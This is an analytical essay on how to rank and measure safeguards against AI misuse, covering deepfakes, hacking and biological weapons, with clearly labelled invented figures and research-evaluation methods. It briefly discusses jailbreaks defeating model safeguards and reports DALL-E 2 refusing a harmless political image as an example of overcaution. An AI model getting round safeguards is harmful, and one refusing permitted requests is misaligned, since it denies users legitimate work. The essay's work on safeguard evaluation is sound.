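Suppose that people make 10,000 attempts a year to create sexual deepfakes (all figures here are invented). In one version, 80% of attempts use a mainstream image tool and 20% use paid nudify sites. The mainstream tool's refusals stop 90% of attempts there, but 30% of those stopped attempts move elsewhere. A payment control on the nudify sites stops 50% of attempts there, but 60% of those stopped attempts move elsewhere. In the other version, only 5% of attempts use the mainstream tool.

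| | Refusal | Payment control |
|---|---|---|
| **80% use the mainstream tool:** attempts covered | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Stopped | 7,200 | 1,000 |
| Prevented after displacement | 5,040 | 400 |
| **5% use the mainstream tool:** attempts covered | 500 | 9,500 |
| Stopped | 450 | 4,750 |
| Prevented after displacement | 315 | 1,900 |

The refusal works equally well in both versions but ranks first in one and last in the other. The order changes when the mainstream tool's share of attempts falls below about 24%.

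This also shows which research is worth funding. If 80% of attempts use the mainstream tool, even a perfect payment control with no displacement would prevent only 2,000 offences. Better evidence about payments therefore couldn't change the ranking, but a survey of which tools offenders use could.

The ranking should show each layer's cost and burden beside its score. Suppose the refusal costs $500,000 a year and wrongly blocks 100,000 harmless requests, while the payment control costs $40,000 and wrongly cuts off 20 lawful merchants. In the version where most people use the mainstream tool, each layer costs about $100 per offence prevented. The refusal blocks about 20 harmless requests for each offence it prevents, and the payment control cuts off one lawful merchant for every 20 offences it prevents. The payment control is therefore the lighter burden only if losing a card account is less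 than about 400 times as bad as having one request refused, and for a small business it could easily be worse than that.

Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and warn that restricting what AI can do may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. In 2023 they found that the image generator DALL-E 2 wouldn't draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They consider restrictions on capabilities justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. The case for strict controls on a few biological capabilities is therefore much stronger than the case for a ban on drawing politicians.

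### Estimating the inputs

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a similar calculation for AI-assisted hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of attack. For each, they combined the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success, first without AI and then with it. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage.

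AI companies usually manage risk by testing whether a model has reached some level of dangerous ability and adding safeguards if it has. One objection is that a company that does only this can't say how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough.

Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't be higher than 1, while a guess at the number of attackers has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

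Their finding suggests that *N* and *H* will usually be the least certain inputs to the score. Both cancel out when an analyst compares two layers against the same offence, as in the deepfake example, but not when the analyst compares a layer against deepfakes with one against weapons. Ranking layers within each case is therefore much safer than putting them all in one list.

### Grading the evidence with EMMIE

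A score of 5,040 looks equally precise whether its inputs are guesses or come from a good trial. In *Introducing EMMIE*, Johnson, Tilley and Bowers (2015) proposed a way to grade the evidence separately. They designed it for reviews of crime-prevention research, but say it also suits single studies with slight changes. EMMIE stands for effect, mechanism, moderators, implementation and economics, each graded from 0 to 4.

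| Part | What a reader needs to know | What earns a 4 | Main use in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Whether crime fell, by how much, and whether it moved | Sound methods throughout, from the search for studies to the statistics | *s* and *d* |
| Mechanism | How the measure works | Data gathered specifically to test the explanation | Whether *s* will last |
| Moderators | Where, and on whom, it works | Data on conditions that the researchers named in advance | Whether *s* holds in a new setting |
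| Implementation | What people have to do, and what gets in the way | A full account of the obstacles and of what a repeat would need | *c* |
| Economics | What it costs | Costs broken down by who bears them | Cost and burden |

Cameras in a car park show why the mechanism matters. They might reduce theft by helping the police catch thieves, frightening thieves away, or reminding drivers to lock their cars. If theft falls but nobody has ever identified a thief from the footage, catching thieves can't be the reason. Similarly, if an AI company bans people quietly, news of its bans can't explain a fall in misuse at other companies.

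Johnson and colleagues recommend reporting the five grades side by side instead of adding them up. They also rate the size of an effect separately from the quality of the evidence for it, so a measure can have a large reported effect and a poor grade for evidence. The College of Policing, which advises police in England and Wales, uses the scheme. The College's *EMMIE Scale* describes effects in words such as "overall reduction", "mixed findings" and "no overall change".

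The restrictions on Grok in January 2026 were followed by a large fall in sexualised images, but there was no comparison group, and the mechanism is unclear because X changed several things at once. The dates of the main changes are public, which helps a little in assessing implementation, but there is almost no information on costs.

Johnson and colleagues expected reviews of ordinary crime prevention to score better on effect than on the other four parts, and their early findings supported this. Research on AI misuse often has the opposite problem. Biologists can explain in detail how DNA screening should stop a dangerous order, but nobody has measured how many attacks it prevents.

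### A ranking for each case

The table ranks the main layers for the three cases. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured all five inputs for any of these layers. The grades simplify the first part of EMMIE. "Fair" means researchers have observed a change in misuse, or in what offenders say about it, without a proper comparison group. "Weak" means the evidence comes from another field, from tests of the layer or from expert opinion. No layer here has a "good" grade, which would require a fall in completed offences compared with a similar place that lacked the layer.

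| Layers, best first | Reason for its place | Evidence of effect | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deepfake:** refusals by mainstream image tools | Stop people acting on a whim, at little cost to lawful users | Fair | Most offenders already use nudify services |
| Removal of the whole category from app stores and search results | Covers many suppliers at once | Weak | Visits to nudify sites rise as fast as app use falls |
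| Persistent payment and hosting pressure | Reduces operators' income | Weak | Operators manage well on cryptocurrency |
| Fast removal of posted images | Reduces harm, but only after publication | Weak | Surveys show that public posting does most of the damage |
| **Intrusion:** software fixes and limits on staff accounts | Work whichever AI model the attacker uses | Weak | Most victims can't install fixes in time |
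| Staged release of the most capable models | Gives defenders time to make repairs | Weak | Open-weight models catch up within weeks |
| Fast action on stolen keys and linked accounts | Can interrupt an attack in progress | Weak | Attackers do most of their work on their own computers |
| Model refusals | Slow novices much more than gangs | Fair for novices, weak for gangs | Novices turn out to cause most of the damage |
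| **Weapon:** checks on DNA orders and customers at every supplier | Don't depend on which model gave the advice | Weak | Offenders can easily make DNA on unchecked machines |
| Model safeguards and monitoring | Reduce help to novices who need repeated advice | Weak | An open-weight model gives the same help |
| Vetted access to advanced biological tools | Limits help to people who already have skills | Weak | AI begins to help trained scientists far more than novices |
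| Damages after the event | The company may be unable to pay | Weak | Compulsory insurance makes companies add safeguards in advance |

The ranking compares having each layer with not having it. Where the mainstream image tools already block deepfakes, the next improvement will come from app stores and search engines. For weapons, the ranking assumes a law that requires every DNA supplier to screen orders. While screening remains voluntary, the safeguards on the most capable models may well matter more.

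The best numbers on the weapon layers are forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With a set of safeguards added to that scenario, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

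On those medians, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. But the figures cover jailbreak protection and compulsory DNA screening together, so they don't show which should rank first. They also depend on the assumption that the most capable models are closed. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so that assumption looks too favourable in December 2026.

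The experts also underestimated AI progress. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. They could still be right about DNA screening, which is closer to their own field, but this error is a reason to treat the 0.4% figure cautiously.

Forecasters do revise their estimates in response to measurements. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, participants saw the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. Their forecasts then moved noticeably closer together, and most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak.

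### When a single success is too many

A layer that stops 90% of deepfakes spares nine-tenths of the potential victims if none are made elsewhere instead, but a layer that stops 90% of attempts at a biological weapon may still let through the one that starts an epidemic.

Suppose a country faces 20 serious attempts over a decade, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 64%. Halving the chance for each attempt halves the expected number of successes, but the chance of at least one is still 40%. The chance for each attempt has to fall to 0.5% to bring the chance of any success below 10%.

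Averages can also mislead because some offenders matter much more than others. If 100 people try to make a weapon and only five can finish, a layer that stops the other 95 has a 95% success rate but prevents no weapons. For weapons, *s* should therefore be measured over the people who would otherwise have succeeded. Hiring skilled people to attack the layer gives a better estimate of this than counting refused requests.

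The size of the harm is just as uneven. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the danger from individuals or very small groups who release an engineered virus. His model multiplies the number of people who could do it by the share who would try, the chance of an epidemic and the likely deaths. The table gives his central estimates and the ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true values.

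| | Without new help from AI | If AI passes two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The thresholds are that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus like influenza, and that it helps them produce a satisfactory plan of attack. The second column describes a world with no extra safeguards. Hong and colleagues' trial found nothing close to a 10-point gain, but it used models from mid-2025.

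The 2,000 figure does not describe a typical year. On Righetti's central estimate, more than 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the averages fell to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. A large part of the expected harm therefore comes from events that are extremely unlikely even if an epidemic begins.

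The upper end of each range for expected deaths is about 250 times the lower end. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave broadly similar central estimates, also with wide ranges. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but none of them has seen a deliberate epidemic to learn from.

With so much uncertainty, it may be better to set a limit on the remaining risk than to look for the layer with the highest score. A developer could then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to do this, and its argument includes a simulation of what happens to misuse after somebody releases a jailbreak.

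The simulation assumes that once the safeguards fail, the model helps as much as it would have without them. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that jailbroken answers are almost as accurate as unrestricted ones. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people try to misuse the model. This is less convincing, because a widely known jailbreak would probably attract people who had not tried before, so a developer should run the simulation again with more attempts.

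### Measuring completed harm

Evaluations should aim to count victims, successful intrusions and weapons actually made, rather than refusals or bans, because the offence may still happen after the company refuses a request or bans a user.

The College of Policing accepts arrests, convictions and self-reported offending as outcome measures in reviews of crime prevention. Arrests are a poor measure of most AI misuse because they depend on how hard the police look. An anonymous survey of teenagers about their use of nudify apps would probably be more accurate, though some would lie.

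It is often better to ask victims. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent. To track change, a survey should ask about the past year, because the number of people who have ever been victims falls very slowly.

The survey would also have to be larger. With about 1,600 people in each country, a national figure of 2.2% would have to fall by about two-fifths before researchers could clearly distinguish the change from chance. Even a larger survey would miss victims who never learned that an image existed.

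Useful measures of intrusion include ransom payments, insurance claims and days of lost work. The number of detected attacks is less reliable, because better detection can raise it while the real number falls. Fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment, and companies may do the same after a break-in.

Cases of weapons misuse are too rare for these methods, so evaluators have to test the layers of defence directly, for example by placing undercover orders for DNA. For the same reason, the layers against weapons misuse may never get a "good" grade for effect.

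### Comparing places and dates

An *interrupted time series* is a long run of measurements taken before and after a change, such as a new control. The analyst fits a trend to the months before the control, extends it past the date the control began and compares it with what happened. This is much better than comparing one month before with one month after, because misuse may already have been rising or falling.

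A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if something else changed at the same time. Companies also tend to act when misuse is at its worst, and an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes. Requests to Grok had been surging for weeks before the restrictions, so some might have stopped anyway as people tired of the joke.

A *comparison group* helps with both problems. Suppose one country removes all nudify apps from its app stores, and reported deepfakes there fall from 1,000 to 600 a month. In a similar country without the measure, they fall by 10%, from 900 to 810. Reports in the first country would probably also have fallen by about 10% without the measure, to 900 a month, so it seems to have prevented about 300 a month.

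Displacement between the two countries would make this estimate too high. If 45 of the comparison country's 810 offences had moved there from the first country, its total would otherwise have been 765, a fall of 15%. The same fall in the first country would have left 850 offences without the removal, so the removal prevented 250 there. Subtracting the 45 that moved gives a net reduction of 205, about a third less than the first estimate. The analyst should therefore choose a comparison group that offenders are unlikely to move to, and measure nearby alternatives separately.

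*Staggered introduction* means starting the same measure in different places on different dates, preferably in random order. Each place serves as a comparison until the measure starts there, and every place eventually gets it. Six countries can be ordered in 720 ways, so if misuse falls in each country just after its own start date, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation.

AI companies often release features in stages, so they could do the same with safeguards at little extra cost. Staging them by country is better than staging them by account. An offender whose account has the new filter can open another account or borrow a friend's, and the comparison would then make the filter look weaker than it is.

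A company shouldn't leave a weapons safeguard off for half of its users to test its effect. A staggered rollout is more suitable for measures such as warning messages, extra checks on free accounts or the removal of search results, where a delay of a few weeks does limited harm. It also suits a control that the company can't introduce everywhere at once.

### Watching for adaptation

Offenders keep adjusting after the evaluation ends. Suppose a layer prevents 500 offences a month at first, and its effect halves every three months as people find ways round it. Over a year it prevents about 2,000 offences, but someone who measured only the first month and multiplied by 12 would estimate 6,000.

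A single evaluation a month after the 1995 methamphetamine closures, or after the booter seizures of December 2022, would have made either operation look much more effective than it was. Measuring again after six and eighteen months would have shown how long the effects lasted. A layer with a small but lasting effect may deserve a higher rank than one with a larger effect that fades.

It also helps to decide in advance which signs of adaptation to look for. Nudify operators might switch to new payment methods, and banned users might return with different email addresses. An extortion group might move routine work to an open-weight model and save its stolen accounts for the difficult parts. Each of these would change a particular input to the score, so the analyst could update that input without starting again.

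A new model can change the ranking even if offenders do nothing differently. If it finds software flaws far better than the last one, staged release becomes more valuable, at least until an open-weight model matches it. The ranking needs to be reviewed after each major release, several times a year at the current pace.

### The missing data

In the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. Companies also differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Without better incident reports, it is hard to know how consistently companies apply their own rules, or how much those rules reduce risk.

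The gaps in evidence vary by type of misuse. Evidence on fake content comes mostly from databases of reported incidents, which can't show how common the harm is. In cybersecurity, investigators can rarely tell whether AI caused a rise in attacks. One study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, so there is often no safeguard to evaluate.

Bengio and colleagues also note that companies' safety frameworks give less attention to intimate images made without consent than to weapons and cyberattacks. This is unfortunate, because these deepfakes are common enough that a company could measure within months whether a control works.

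Companies have published more since then. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is much more detailed than a count of bans, but it doesn't track people after their bans, so researchers can't use it to estimate *d*. To calculate the score, outside researchers would need the following from each large developer.

| Number needed | What the developer would have to release |
|---|---|
| Attempts, *N* | Estimated offenders per month for each offence, and the dates when detection rules changed |
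| Coverage, *c* | Which products, countries and kinds of account each safeguard covers |
| Share stopped, *s* | How many people gave up after a refusal, and how many later got what they wanted |
| Displacement, *d* | How soon banned people returned, and how many of them other companies recognised |
| Harm, *H* | What investigators learned about victims and losses, including cases where they found none |
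| Burden | Wrongful refusals and bans, successful appeals and the delay to lawful work |

The number of attempts is the hardest figure to obtain, because a company can't count misuse that it never noticed. It can estimate the number by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations that no filter flagged. If they find three harmful ones in 10,000, a service with 100 million such conversations probably missed about 30,000. With only three cases, the true number could be from about 6,000 to 88,000, so rare offences would need a much larger sample.

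Reading random conversations intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Companies can reduce the intrusion by removing names and limiting who reads the sample, and they need to publish only the totals. Offenders might also learn from the results, especially if a company reveals which requests its filters miss. The company could give those details to a government institute or approved researchers, and publish them after fixing the weakness.

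Commercial secrecy is a harder obstacle, since a company that reports more misuse than its competitors may look worse only because it searched more carefully. A legal requirement for all companies to report misuse would reduce this problem. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already include incident reporting, though Bengio and colleagues say it is too early to know how such rules will affect risk. Incident reports also cover only a safeguard's failures, and an evaluator needs to know about the attempts it stopped as well.

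The dates and coverage of each safeguard would be the easiest data for a company to release, because they contain nothing about individual users. Researchers can use them with victim surveys or police records to begin a time series, even if the company releases nothing else.
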